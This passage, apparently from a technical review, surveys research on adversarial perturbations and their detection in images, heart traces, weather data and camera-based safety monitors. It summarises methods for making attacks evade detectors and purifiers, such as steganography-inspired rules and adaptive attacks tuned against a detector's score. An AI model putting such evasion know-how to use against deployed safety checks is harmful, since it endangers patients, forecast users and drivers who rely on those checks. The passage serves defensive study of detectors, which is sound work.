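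Their best detector, SRNet, is a neural network for finding hidden messages that avoids pooling to preserve fine detail. They trained it on one-step attacks and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of clean ImageNet photographs. It then caught 93.3% of the images produced by an L2 version of PGD, an attack it had not been trained on.

The attacks adjusted PGD perturbations using rules from steganography that estimate how detectable each change will be. Some rules favoured changes in textured areas, and another also encouraged neighbouring pixels and colour channels to change in the same direction. The table compares PGD perturbations before and after these adjustments. The second detector applies a linear classifier to features from a colour version of the Spatial Rich Model.

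| Perturbation | Attack success | Typical change per value | Caught by SRNet | Caught by the second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steganographic rules | 88.0% | 0.22/255 | 93.3% | 81.2% |
| Favouring texture | 88.2% | 0.29/255 | 82.6% | 72% |
| Favouring agreement with neighbours | 88.0% | 0.43/255 | 44.2% | 5.4% |
| The same, with larger changes allowed | 88.2% | 0.60/255 | 20.7% | 3.8% |

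Attack success hardly changed, so weaker attacks can't explain the fall in detection. The perturbations also became larger, which would normally make them easier to catch. These results are the clearest evidence so far that how a perturbation is arranged affects how easily it is detected. The second detector's final rate was below its 5% false positive rate, so it flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. The chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet rose from 5.9% to 69.9%, and Bonnet and colleagues conclude that these tools help attackers more than defenders.

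The experiment provides only limited evidence about smoothness. Coherence between neighbouring pixels doesn't confine a perturbation to low frequencies, and most of these changes were no larger than a level or two on the 8-bit scale. The detectors also weren't trained on the adjusted perturbations, and Bonnet and colleagues left that retraining for future work. Retraining might recover much of the lost detection, as training on SmoothFool did for attacks of similar smoothness.

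Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce the very high detection rates that Liu and colleagues had reported for the Spatial Rich Model. In their tests, the model detected only 65% to 80% of ordinary attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. They suggest that finer attacks or the rounding of pixel values may explain the difference.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the smoothness of attacks at a fixed success rate and measured how often a detector flagged them. Duhme and colleagues compared the smoothness of equally effective attacks but did not measure detection.

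Tests of detectors tend to vary other properties. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, varying the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.1 for four standard attacks on CIFAR-10. As the budget grew, one of the detector's two component scores generally separated clean and attacked images better, while the other often did worse. Stronger attacks therefore aren't always easier to detect, which is another reason to vary one property at a time.

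### When the model itself relies on fine detail

Smoothing can also make an attack fail if the target model relies on fine detail. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, encountered this in a competition whose participants generated fake faces and tried to get them past deepfake detectors. These detectors classify images as real or generated, and here they are the attack's targets, not separate detectors of perturbations.

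Kim and colleagues first blurred their perturbations to concentrate them at low frequencies. This worked against detectors that examine an image's frequencies, but it fooled none of the detectors that use steganalysis residuals. Kim and colleagues explain that the blur left the attack with no usable gradient through these residual-based detectors, which begin with filters that remove most slowly varying patterns before they reach the rest of the network. The attack was also allowed changes of only 2/255, so very little of a smooth perturbation could have survived the filters. After they dropped the blur and changed the attack in other ways, it evaded the residual-based detector on 83.4% of images.

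A filter that removes smooth perturbations can therefore hide an attack if it is part of the detector, or stop the attack if it is applied to the classifier's input. A classifier that used only fine residuals would be hard to fool with a smooth perturbation, but it would be useless for most tasks because much of what identifies a dog or a road sign is at lower frequencies. The zero success rate also came from one early version of the attack, and a search that doesn't need gradients might have succeeded.

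The same study tested a separate alarm for perturbations. It applies a median filter three pixels wide to an image and measures how much a deepfake detector's output changes, much as Feature Squeezing compares a classifier's outputs. The alarm worked broadly with only one of six deepfake detectors built on the same CLIP network, reaching AUCs of 0.81 to 0.98 on four types of attacked images. Its signal collapsed after JPEG compression at a quality of 70, which mainly discards fine detail. This suggests that the alarm relied on fine detail and would probably be less likely to detect a smooth perturbation.

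### Checking whether an input fits a learned model

A detector can check whether its input resembles the patterns a model has learned, instead of looking for noise. MagNet does this with images. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) does it with the predictions of a robot's world model, a network that takes the current camera image and predicts the next few moments in compressed form. A planner or a safety check may rely on this prediction, so an attacker can do harm by changing the camera image until the prediction is wrong.

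The world model predicts futures by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so it has learned what plausible futures look like. The detector runs the model on a predicted future at several low noise levels and measures the average size of the model's output, which specifies how the prediction should change. A large average suggests that the prediction doesn't look like the futures the model has learned.

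On eight tasks, the detector's AUC was 0.89 at an attack budget of 0.1, and 1.00 at budgets of 0.2 and 0.4. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 62% of attacks at the smallest budget and all of them at the larger two. Simpler statistics, such as the average or largest magnitude of the predicted values, did no better than chance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about 26/255, well above the usual 8/255, so these attacks may have been easier to notice than typical ones.

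The study then tested an adaptive attack designed to corrupt the prediction while lowering the detector's score. In the table, corruption is one minus the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean predictions, so zero means they point in the same direction. The detector's average score for clean predictions was 0.369.

| Weight on avoiding detection | Corruption | Share of original corruption | Detector's score | AUC |
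|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 100% | 0.562 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 86% | 0.407 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 56% | 0.345 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 23% | 0.337 | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can avoid detection only by giving up the corruption. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that avoiding detection reduces the corruption. At a weight of 2, the detector already rated attacked predictions as more normal than clean ones, but the attack kept more than half of its effect. The attack lost most of its effect only at a weight of 8, and even then it caused considerably more corruption than random noise with a budget of 0.2, which caused 0.013.

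An AUC of 0.06 is also a sign that the attack went too far. The attacked predictions had unusually low scores, so a detector that flagged low scores instead of high ones would have had an AUC of 0.94. A careful attacker would aim for the average clean score instead. Interpolating between the second and third rows suggests that the attack would then keep about two thirds of its original corruption, which may be enough for the attacker, though the test covered only four tasks.

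A safety gate built on the denoiser had an AUC of 1.00 in a pilot with three trials, but the AUC fell to 0.771 in a larger test with 179 trials.

The attacks in this study used sign steps and were not smooth. The detector examines the prediction rather than the pixels, so it doesn't rely on the perturbation being grainy. A smooth change to the camera image should be just as detectable if it corrupts the prediction in the same way. But a smooth change might instead produce a plausible but wrong prediction, and nobody has measured how often that happens. Attempts to steer the prediction towards a chosen scene had little success, which suggests that such errors are hard to produce on purpose, at least with this attack.

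Few of the other detectors have been tested against an attacker who knows about them. Wang and colleagues try to make such attacks harder by using a secret key to select the patterns the detector uses. They support this with a theoretical argument, and acknowledge that an attacker who could query the detector many times might still defeat it. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* predicts that an attack aimed at its detector's score could bring the score close to the clean value, but would succeed less often or need a larger perturbation. The paper doesn't measure either effect.

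### Removing the perturbation with a diffusion model

Diffusion models can also clean an image before a classifier receives it, which is called purification. The purifier adds random noise meant to obscure the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and return a natural-looking image.

Smooth perturbations should be harder to remove this way. The added noise has the same average power at every frequency, while a photograph's power is mostly at low frequencies, so a moderate amount of noise hides fine detail but leaves broad shading visible. The diffusion model has to generate new fine detail, but it can largely keep the shading, including any smooth perturbation.

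The first results seem to contradict this. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) tested purification on three ImageNet classifiers against five kinds of attack, which changed the image's pixels, the magnitudes or phases of its frequency components, or combinations of these. The perturbations were mainly high-frequency for ResNet-50 and mid-to-low-frequency for the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five attacks.

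| Classifier | Clean | Clean, purified | Attacked | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 70.1% | 7.5% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B | 80.5% | 76.0% | 0.9% | 74.7% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | 78.8% | 0.01% | 77.3% |

Purification restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked at least as well for the two transformers, where the perturbations were coarser, as it did for ResNet-50. After purification, the transformers' accuracy on attacked images was within two percentage points of their accuracy on clean ones, while the gap for ResNet-50 was 4.5 points.

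These attacks appear to have targeted the classifier alone, and they used a penalty to keep the perturbations small. A small perturbation that only just changes the label may stop working after almost any alteration, even if much of it survives. The attacks could also use every frequency. The results therefore support purification against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but they don't cover perturbations designed to survive it.

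A purifier can also serve as a detector by raising an alarm when purification changes the predicted label. The change in accuracy gives a lower limit on how often this would happen. For ViT-B, purification raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.9% to 74.7%, so at least 73.8% of them would have triggered the alarm. At least 4.5% of clean images would also have triggered it. The true rate for clean images is probably higher, because labels that changed from wrong to right would offset some of those that changed from right to wrong in the net change in accuracy.

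Some purifiers deliberately keep low frequencies. The 2025 method in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* replaces the low-frequency magnitudes of the purified image with those of the attacked image and keeps the low-frequency phases within a range around the attacked image's phases. This preserves the content of the photograph, and the method outperformed most current defences in the paper's tests. It would also tend to preserve a smooth perturbation, though this is an inference from the design, not a measured result.

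Attacks that account for purification have been much more successful. *DiffBreak* (2024) reports perturbations that defeat purification even when the defender purifies the image several times and takes a majority vote among the resulting labels. The paper also argues that earlier tests overstated how safe purification was, because they used inaccurate gradients and judged each attacked image by a single random purification.

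*TARO* (2026) repeated the low-frequency version of this attack on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to 0.0% with both standard purifiers it tested. This is far worse than Amerehi and Healy's result, but the two studies used different images and attacks, so the difference can't be attributed to low frequencies alone. Two newer purifiers, including the one *TARO* introduces, kept accuracies of 85% and 90% under the same attack. An attack designed around the newer purifiers might do better against them, just as this one did against the older ones.

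## Heart monitors and weather observations

Fine noise is easier to see in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, than in a photograph of grass or fur, because the ECG line is nearly flat between beats. Maps of air temperature also change gradually from place to place. In both kinds of data, roughness is an obvious sign of tampering, so attackers can hide their changes better by making them smooth. Experiments on ECGs support this, at least for human readers. In weather forecasting, the attack that did best against a statistical test relies more on being small than on being smooth.

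### Square waves in a heart trace

Under an L-infinity budget, PGD pushes most values of a perturbation towards one of two limits, $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. In a photograph, this changes the shades slightly. In a heart trace, it moves the line up or down, so the line jumps like a square wave. A beating heart doesn't produce such jumps. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) draws the same numbers as a line and as a strip of grey shades, and a change of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 is much easier to see in the line.

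An early attack avoided the jumps by building the smoothing into the search. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition. It sorts recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm linked to strokes), other rhythms and noise. The attack adjusts a hidden signal $\theta$ and adds the average of several blurred copies of it to the trace:

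$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta * K_i$$

Each $K_i$ is a Gaussian filter of a different width, cut off at a fixed length. The five filters are 5 to 19 samples long, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds. This is the hidden-variable method described earlier for images, with several blurs instead of one. The blur comes after the sign step, so no hard edges remain.

The published widths imply that the averaged filter keeps about 79% of the amplitude of a wave at 10 cycles per second, 22% at 30 and 5% at 75. Most of the amplitude kept at 30 cycles per second comes through the narrowest filter. Mixing widths therefore lets the attack include some moderately fast changes that a wide filter alone would remove.

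The attack changed the network's diagnosis on 74% of the traces it had originally classified correctly. Two medical specialists then compared 250 attacked traces with their originals and judged that, on average, both traces belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs. The network's errors therefore had little to do with real changes in what the traces showed.

The specialists also tried to tell attacked traces from originals, in 100 pairs for each kind of attack. They identified 95% of the attacked traces from ordinary PGD but only 62% of the smoothed ones, where guessing would give 50%. The AUC is the probability of ranking a random attacked trace as more suspicious than a random original, so these scores are roughly equivalent to AUCs of 0.95 and 0.62. However, each pair showed the same heartbeats with and without the attack, which makes the comparison easier than one between two random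 traces. The two specialists scored 65% and 59% on the smoothed traces. Their combined score is clearly better than chance, but 59% alone is weak evidence that the second specialist noticed any difference.

Some of the drop from 95% to 62% may be due to smaller perturbations. Blurring shrinks a perturbation, and if every value of $\theta$ were at the limit with a random sign, the blurred version would be only about 31% as large. An optimised $\theta$ probably changes sign less often, so blurring shrinks it less. If both attacks had the same limit, the smoothed perturbations were still somewhat smaller than the unsmoothed ones.

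Han and colleagues also tested the attack's robustness by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of half the attack's limit, to a successful perturbation and smoothing the result again. For one trace, all 1,000 resulting perturbations still fooled the network, and noise could produce new working perturbations for 87.6% of the attacked traces. This suggests that detectors that compare a model's outputs before and after smoothing might miss the attack, although the test smoothed only the perturbation and a detector would have to smooth the whole trace.

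### Measuring roughness in a line

Chen and colleagues kept their perturbations smooth with a penalty instead of a blur. They measured roughness as the variance of the differences between neighbouring values:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

A perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1 has differences of +2 and −2, so its roughness is 4. A slow wave with the same height and a period of 100 samples has a roughness of about 0.002. A steady ramp has a roughness of zero because all its differences are equal, although Chen and colleagues write that zero roughness means the perturbation is constant. A very slow ramp looks like the baseline drift that ECG devices routinely filter out, so a device may remove a perturbation even if its roughness is low.

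The attack succeeded almost every time against a 34-layer network trained on data from the same competition. In an online study, 57 people without medical training saw an original trace and two attacked versions, and chose the version that looked closer to the original. The majority chose the version made with the roughness penalty over the one made with an L2 penalty in 81.34% of 600 comparisons.

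Three cardiologists also classified a shuffled set of 48 original and attacked traces. They gave every attacked trace, including those made with the L2 penalty, the same label as its original, so smoothness showed no advantage in this test. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cardiologists relied on the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes fell in the troughs. The cardiologists noticed the small changes but thought that instrument noise might have caused them.

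### One smooth pattern for every patient

The 2025 attack by Jia and Liao smooths its gradients and uses the same perturbation for every patient. The perturbation stays below 15 cycles per second and changes each lead (the voltage between a particular set of electrodes) by at most 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, which is large enough to see. Jia and Liao argue that clinicians dismiss high-frequency jitter as a technical fault, so an attack has to look like a biological signal to get past them.

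The attacks had no target diagnosis, but 90.2% of the successful ones made the network report a heart attack. The perturbation raises the ST segment, the stretch of the trace just after the main spike, and a raised ST segment is a recognised sign of a heart attack. Jia and Liao say that cardiologists found the changes plausible, but they give no figures for that assessment. If a cardiologist also diagnosed a heart attack from the altered trace, the change would have altered the trace's meaning for a person too. It would then be closer to forged evidence than to an adversarial perturbation, and comparing the network's diagnosis with the clinician's would not reveal it.

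A defender can also exploit the use of the same pattern for everyone. Suppose a monitor lines up 100 attacked recordings by their starting points and averages them. The patients' heartbeats fall at different times, so averaging shrinks them about tenfold, while the shared pattern keeps its full strength. This could expose even a perfectly smooth pattern if the attacker reuses it at the same position in each recording.

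The same study compared ways of hardening the network. Ordinary adversarial training made it 90.2% robust to the smooth attack. Training on smooth attacks alone left it 2.98% robust to PGD, slightly worse than the 4.1% of a network with no adversarial training. This fits the finding by Maiya and colleagues that training at middle or high frequencies protects images more broadly than training at low ones. Jia and Liao don't say whether they computed a new smooth perturbation for the hardened network. If they reused the old one, 90.2% is probably too high.

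### Automatic checks on heart traces

None of these three attack studies tested an automatic detector. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) came closest. It used an ensemble of networks to classify the same trace and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. A clinician could then review the uncertain cases.

Conventionally trained networks often share the same weaknesses, so one perturbation can make them all give the same wrong answer. Wiedeman and Wang therefore trained the networks in an ensemble to rely on different features, and in some versions gave each network a different band of frequencies. They tested the ensembles against PGD and the smoothed attack of Han and colleagues, aiming both attacks at every network in the group. On the single-lead data, combining feature training with separate frequency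 bands gave the most useful uncertainty estimates under strong attacks. This makes sense for smooth perturbations, because they have little effect on a network that receives only high frequencies.

Uncertainty is an indirect sign of tampering. Wiedeman and Wang measured how often the ensemble was uncertain when it was wrong, and how often it was correct when it was certain. An unusual but genuine trace can also make the ensemble uncertain, and an attacked trace that it classifies correctly may not. No published study appears to have run a dedicated tampering detector on smoothly perturbed heart traces and reported how many it detected at a known false positive rate.

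Smoothed perturbations have also been used to train models. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, wanted to detect weak pumping of the heart in children at hospitals with little data. They used the five filters of Han and colleagues to create variations of existing traces, making the changes in the compressed representations of a network trained on children's traces. They then trained the model on variations of the traces for which its predictions were least certain.

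With 10% of the training data, using the variations brought the AUC to within 0.03 of that of a model trained on all of it. For patients with pacemakers, the AUC for the most severe category rose from 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.69 for the model trained on all the data. These AUCs measure how well the model detects heart disease. The gains show that the variations are useful for training, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the model resists attacks.

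### How weather services check observations

Weather services receive measurements from satellites, land stations, balloons, aircraft and ships, and some of those measurements are wrong. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, describe the quality control as hand-written rules. These check whether a measurement agrees with nearby and earlier measurements, and whether it is reasonably close to a prior estimate, such as a short forecast made from earlier data.

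Suppose a weather station reports 30 °C when its neighbours report about 20 °C, its own reading an hour earlier was 20 °C, and the short-range forecast was 20 °C. The reading fails all three checks. A reading of 20.5 °C would pass, because checks strict enough to reject it would also reject much of the good data. If the thermometer and the forecast each have a typical error of 1 °C, they differ by more than 0.5 °C about 72% of the time.

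The check against neighbours works best on isolated errors. If all the stations in a region shift by a similar amount, their readings still match, and only the other two checks can detect the change. A slow drift can weaken those checks too, because each short forecast uses the previous estimate of the atmosphere.

The measurements that pass go into data assimilation, which combines them with the short forecast to estimate the weather at every point of a regular grid. The process allows for errors in both, so an attacker can disguise changes to the measurements as expected errors.

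### Changes smaller than ordinary error

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, a diffusion model from Google that predicts the weather 12 hours at a time. It starts from the two most recent states of the atmosphere, each with more than 5 million values at 65,160 grid points. They assume the attacker knows the model and controls one of about 100 weather satellites. Such satellites pass over nearly every grid point twice a day, so the attack can change values anywhere on Earth. For each variable, the changes must average zero and may raise the noise by at most 0.25%.

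The attack tried to create false two-day forecasts of extreme weather at 100 populated places. On average, it needed to raise the noise by about 0.08% for wind and temperature and by less than 0.05% for rain. At the full 0.25%, it raised the forecast temperature by an average of 24.6 °C. It could also hide real events. In a test on data from 2005, it moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

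These percentages probably understate the size of the changes. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so if the ordinary error is 1 degree, a perturbation with a typical size of 0.04 degrees raises the total to $\sqrt{1 + 0.04^2} \approx 1.0008$ degrees. An increase of 0.08% in the total noise therefore corresponds to a perturbation 4% as large as the ordinary error. A perturbation of that size is still far too small for the usual checks to detect at any single point.

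A defender could instead look for a slight rise in the variance across the whole grid. Imgrund and colleagues did this with a chi-square test, which divides each squared error by its normal variance and adds up the results. With $N$ independent errors and no attack, the sum averages $N$ and varies by about $\sqrt{2N}$. The attack in the example raises the average by 0.16%. To catch half of such attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, the test would need about 4.2 million independent errors.

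The grid has enough values in principle, but far fewer are independent because errors at nearby points tend to be similar. The defender would also have to know the normal error, which changes over time and from place to place, to within a small fraction of a percent. Imgrund and colleagues favored the defender by assuming that the variance was constant and perfectly known. The table gives the estimated probability of detecting each attack when it uses just enough noise to create a false extreme.

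| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM, designed for image generators | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker, designed for robot controllers | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| The new attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The test caught the older attacks because they needed more noise to have the same effect. The new attack doesn't require the perturbation to be smooth. The paper doesn't give the test's false positive rate, so the table is more useful for comparing the attacks than for judging how well the test would work in practice.

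Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection isn't viable. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the test measures only the total variance, not how the changes are arranged. A defender with the same model could calculate which patterns would push a forecast towards an extreme and look for them.

The earlier calculation for invented photographs can estimate how much this could help. For the perturbation that is 4% as large as the ordinary error, and assuming only 50,000 errors are independent, a detector that knew the exact pattern would separate attacked and clean states by about 9 standard deviations and almost never miss an attack. A real defender would have to guess the pattern. If the guess had a correlation of 0.1 with the true perturbation, the separation would shrink to 0.9 standard deviations and the AUC would be about 0.74. Nobody appears to have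 tried this on weather data.

The attack would also be harder to carry out in practice. It changed the assimilated grid directly, but a real attacker would have to change the satellite's measurements and predict how assimilation would combine them with the other data. The attacker would then have to maintain the changes as new forecasts replaced the old ones.

### Keeping a weather map realistic

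*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) sets explicit conditions for a convincing false observation. It should be close to the original, as measured by the average absolute change, and realistic in space and time. An attacked map counts as realistic if it changes two statistics very little. The first is Moran's I, which is high when nearby places have similar values. The second is the correlation of each location's values with its own earlier values.

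FABLE's settings favour finely detailed perturbations, although one might expect these conditions to favour smooth ones. The attack splits the data into coarse and fine components by taking averages and differences of neighbouring values, and it penalises changes to the finest components least.

Suppose two neighbouring places are both 5 degrees above average and a third place is 4 degrees above. The statistics depend on products of such values, here 5 × 4 + 5 × 4 = 40. Raising one neighbour by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the total at 40, while raising both by 0.1 increases it to 40.8. When the map is smooth, fine changes like the first mostly cancel out, and coarse changes like the second add up. A detector that measured only these correlations could therefore miss a small, rough perturbation of a smooth map.

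Whether a pattern counts as fine depends on the grid spacing. In the experiment that tested detectors, the grid points were 5.625 degrees apart, so the finest possible wave was about 1,250 kilometres long at the equator. A pattern that alternates from one grid point to the next may be rough for the model and still cover a large part of a continent.

Deng and colleagues tested three standard anomaly detectors on temperature data for FourCastNet, another AI weather model. The first learns the main patterns of variation in its data and flags inputs that don't fit them. Isolation Forest flags inputs that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest, and Local Outlier Factor flags inputs in sparser regions than their neighbours. All three used statistics from the coarse and fine components. The last column gives the false positive rates implied by the reported precision, assuming the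 test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs.

| Detector | FABLE inputs caught | Random-noise inputs caught | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main patterns (PCA) | 7% | 100% | 3% |
| Isolation Forest | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Local Outlier Factor | 53% | 100% | 30% |

None of the three detectors separated FABLE's inputs from clean ones well at a tolerable false positive rate. Deng and colleagues suggest that Isolation Forest is the more suitable kind of detector, but assuming equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, it would flag half of the clean ones, which makes it useless as an alarm.

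FABLE's small advantage over the strongest competing attack could come from making a smaller change and having less effect, so the comparison doesn't show that fine detail is a better disguise than smoothness. The competing attack's perturbations were more than twice as large as FABLE's, but the detectors caught it only slightly more often, and it moved the forecast much closer to the attacker's target. The random noise was much easier to catch because it was about 20 times as large as FABLE's perturbations.

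In *Forecasting Fails*, a December 2025 study of FourCastNet, Arif, Chen and colleagues do use smoothness. They restricted their attack to chosen variables and regions and added a total variation penalty. The penalty applies only when a weather map becomes rougher than the average over a five-day period, so the attack gains nothing by being smoother than ordinary weather. Adding the penalty made the changes blend into their surroundings instead of leaving a visible patch over South America. Arif and colleagues infer from such maps that the attack is hard to detect, but they didn't test a detector.

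They also argue that the perturbations are small because their overall L2 norm is lower than that of random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The perturbation's norm was 0.565 times the noise's when the attack changed the temperature everywhere, and 0.105 times when it changed only the patch. But the noise covered all 20 variables across the globe, while the attack concentrated its changes in temperature. The typical temperature change was about 2.5 times as large as the noise when the attack covered the globe, and twice as large inside the patch when it changed only the patch.

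The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 in standardised units. Near-surface temperature has a standard deviation of about 21 degrees in the data used by Deng and colleagues. If Arif and colleagues standardised their data similarly, the typical changes were about 12 to 16 degrees. A smooth change of that size would be consistent with neighbouring values but should fail a comparison with a recent short forecast.

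### Evidence beyond smoothness

Heart traces and weather maps follow rules that a perturbation can break however smooth it is. A standard heart recording includes three leads that measure the voltages between the right arm, the left arm and the left leg:

$$\text{I} = V_{\text{left arm}} - V_{\text{right arm}}, \qquad \text{II} = V_{\text{leg}} - V_{\text{right arm}}, \qquad \text{III} = V_{\text{leg}} - V_{\text{left arm}}$$

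Lead I plus lead III equals lead II at every moment. If an attack raises all three leads by 0.1 millivolts, I + III exceeds II by 0.1 millivolts. The constraints listed by Jia and Liao don't include this rule, so checking the sum might expose their perturbation. An attacker who knew about the check could obey the rule, but would have less freedom in choosing the perturbation. The check is also impossible on a smartwatch that records only one lead.

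Han and colleagues point out that people use coarse features to read heart traces, such as the interval between beats, which small perturbations hardly change. A monitor could also measure those intervals separately and raise an alarm if the network reported atrial fibrillation when the rhythm was perfectly regular. This wouldn't help against a forged ST segment, because the attack imitates the medical sign itself. A blood test for heart damage would help in that case, since changing the trace can't affect the blood.

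Chen and colleagues note that comparing a trace with the patient's earlier recordings can catch an attacker who swaps in another person's trace, because heart traces are nearly as individual as fingerprints. The comparison is less useful against a small perturbation, which leaves those individual features in place.

In weather data, physical laws link variables that an attacker might change separately. Arif and colleagues altered the temperature and left the related wind and pressure values unchanged. They present this as a success for the attack, but the mismatch could reveal the attack to a detector, since a real warm spell would usually affect wind and pressure too. Deng and colleagues also changed one variable at a time and describe consistency between variables as a challenge for future attacks.

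Another check is to compare the AI model's forecast with a traditional one, which simulates the physics directly. Imgrund and colleagues consider doing this whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather. That could expose an attack that adds a false storm, but an attack that hides a real one would never trigger the check. Disagreement between the two forecasts also doesn't prove tampering, because the AI model sometimes predicts real extremes earlier and more accurately than the simulation.

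Redundant sensors may be more useful if the defender tests each source separately. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that an average satellite accounts for just over 1% of the total observation error. If that is a share of the variance, an attacker who controls one satellite must raise its variance by about 16% to raise the total by 0.16%. The defender would then need only about 420 independent errors, instead of 4.2 million, to catch half of such attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. This is a rough calculation, and an attacker with several satellites could spread the changes among them. Hospitals rarely have a hundred sensors recording one patient's heart, but they can record the patient again on a separate machine.

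Provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and who has handled it, doesn't depend on the shape of the perturbation. Han and colleagues recommend certifying that nobody has altered a recording between the device and the analysis. This would stop someone who intercepts heart traces on their way to a server, but not an attacker who alters the signal before the device records it. Chen and colleagues simulated such an attack, in which electromagnetic interference adds the perturbation during the measurement. It usually succeeded more than 97% of the time when the interference lasted for the whole recording. Certification would also fail for weather data if the satellite's operator is the attacker, because the false measurements would carry a genuine signature.

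## Camera-based safety monitors and how to test them

A car that loses track of the vehicle ahead has very little time to recover, whereas a hospital can repeat a doubtful heart recording. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) describe a car with a 10-frame-per-second camera approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software drops the vehicle after the object detector misses it in 9 consecutive frames, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. A safety monitor therefore has at most 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds, to notice the failure and respond.

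If the perception model's output looks unreliable, the monitor has to trigger a fallback, but Ferreira and colleagues note that most studies focus on raising the alarm and include little about what should happen next. The common fallbacks for a car are to hand control to the driver, which is hazardous when there is no time to react, and to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a highway. An easier option for a surveillance system is to have a guard check the picture.

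### What a monitor has to catch

Perception can fail for several reasons. The input may be novel, meaning it contains something outside the model's categories, such as a dog on the road when the model has no class for dogs. A faulty sensor can add noise or shift pixels, and fog or darkness can degrade the image without changing what is in the scene. A familiar object may look unfamiliar, like an overturned truck. An attacker may have altered an otherwise ordinary input. The model can also be wrong about an ordinary image.

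These failures leave different evidence and need different remedies. Ferreira and colleagues report that checks on noise and lighting work well for sensor defects and bad weather but miss subtler changes, including new kinds of object. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a dog passes every such check, and a smooth perturbation can pass for the same reason. A backup camera helps with a broken lens but not with an unfamiliar object such as an overturned truck, because both cameras would show the same thing.

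*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor, using the example of finding a runway during landing. The first checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, the second whether the input resembles the training data, and the third whether the model is behaving abnormally. A smooth attack on a clear day would pass the first check and might pass the second. The third has the best chance of catching it, because the attack has to make the model err.

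### Patches and textures

Attacks on physical objects rely on large shapes because fine detail rarely survives printing and distance. A monitor that looks for fine noise can still catch the cruder attacks. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, tested such a defence in a driving simulator. The defence blacked out areas with a lot of fine detail but no abrupt changes in depth, and corrected unnatural colours. The object detector's average precision was 44.67 on clean scenes and 19.33 on attacked ones. The defence raised it to 44.33 against ordinary patches and 38.00 against a greyscale patch adapted to the defence. With the fine-detail check alone, the score was 18.33, no better than with no defence.

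Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, look for strong patterns of several sizes. They convert the image to grey and apply the Haar wavelet transform, which compares pixels in blocks of two by two. For a block with $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ in the bottom row, it computes

$$\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad \tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad \tfrac12(a+d-b-c),\quad \tfrac12(a+b+c+d)$$

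The first three numbers measure the contrast between left and right, between top and bottom, and between the two diagonals. The fourth is twice the block's average and is used at the next level, where the same comparison covers blocks of four by four pixels. The level after that covers blocks of eight by eight.

At each level, the method combines the three contrasts into one strength, averages it over neighbouring blocks and flags areas above a threshold. The threshold is 0.17 at the first level and doubles with each further level, because the averages double too. The method then blurs every flagged area and passes the image to an adversarially trained object detector. It repeats this with zero to three levels and merges the results, because a pattern's size in the image depends on the person's distance from the camera.

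In a checkerboard of brightness 0.3 and 0.7 with single-pixel squares, the diagonal contrast at the first level is 0.4, well above the threshold of 0.17. If the squares are 4 pixels wide and line up with the blocks, the contrast is zero at the first two levels but 1.6 at the third, where the threshold is 0.68. A brightness wave that repeats every 64 pixels is too gradual to reach any of the three thresholds on a plain background, even if it runs from black to white.

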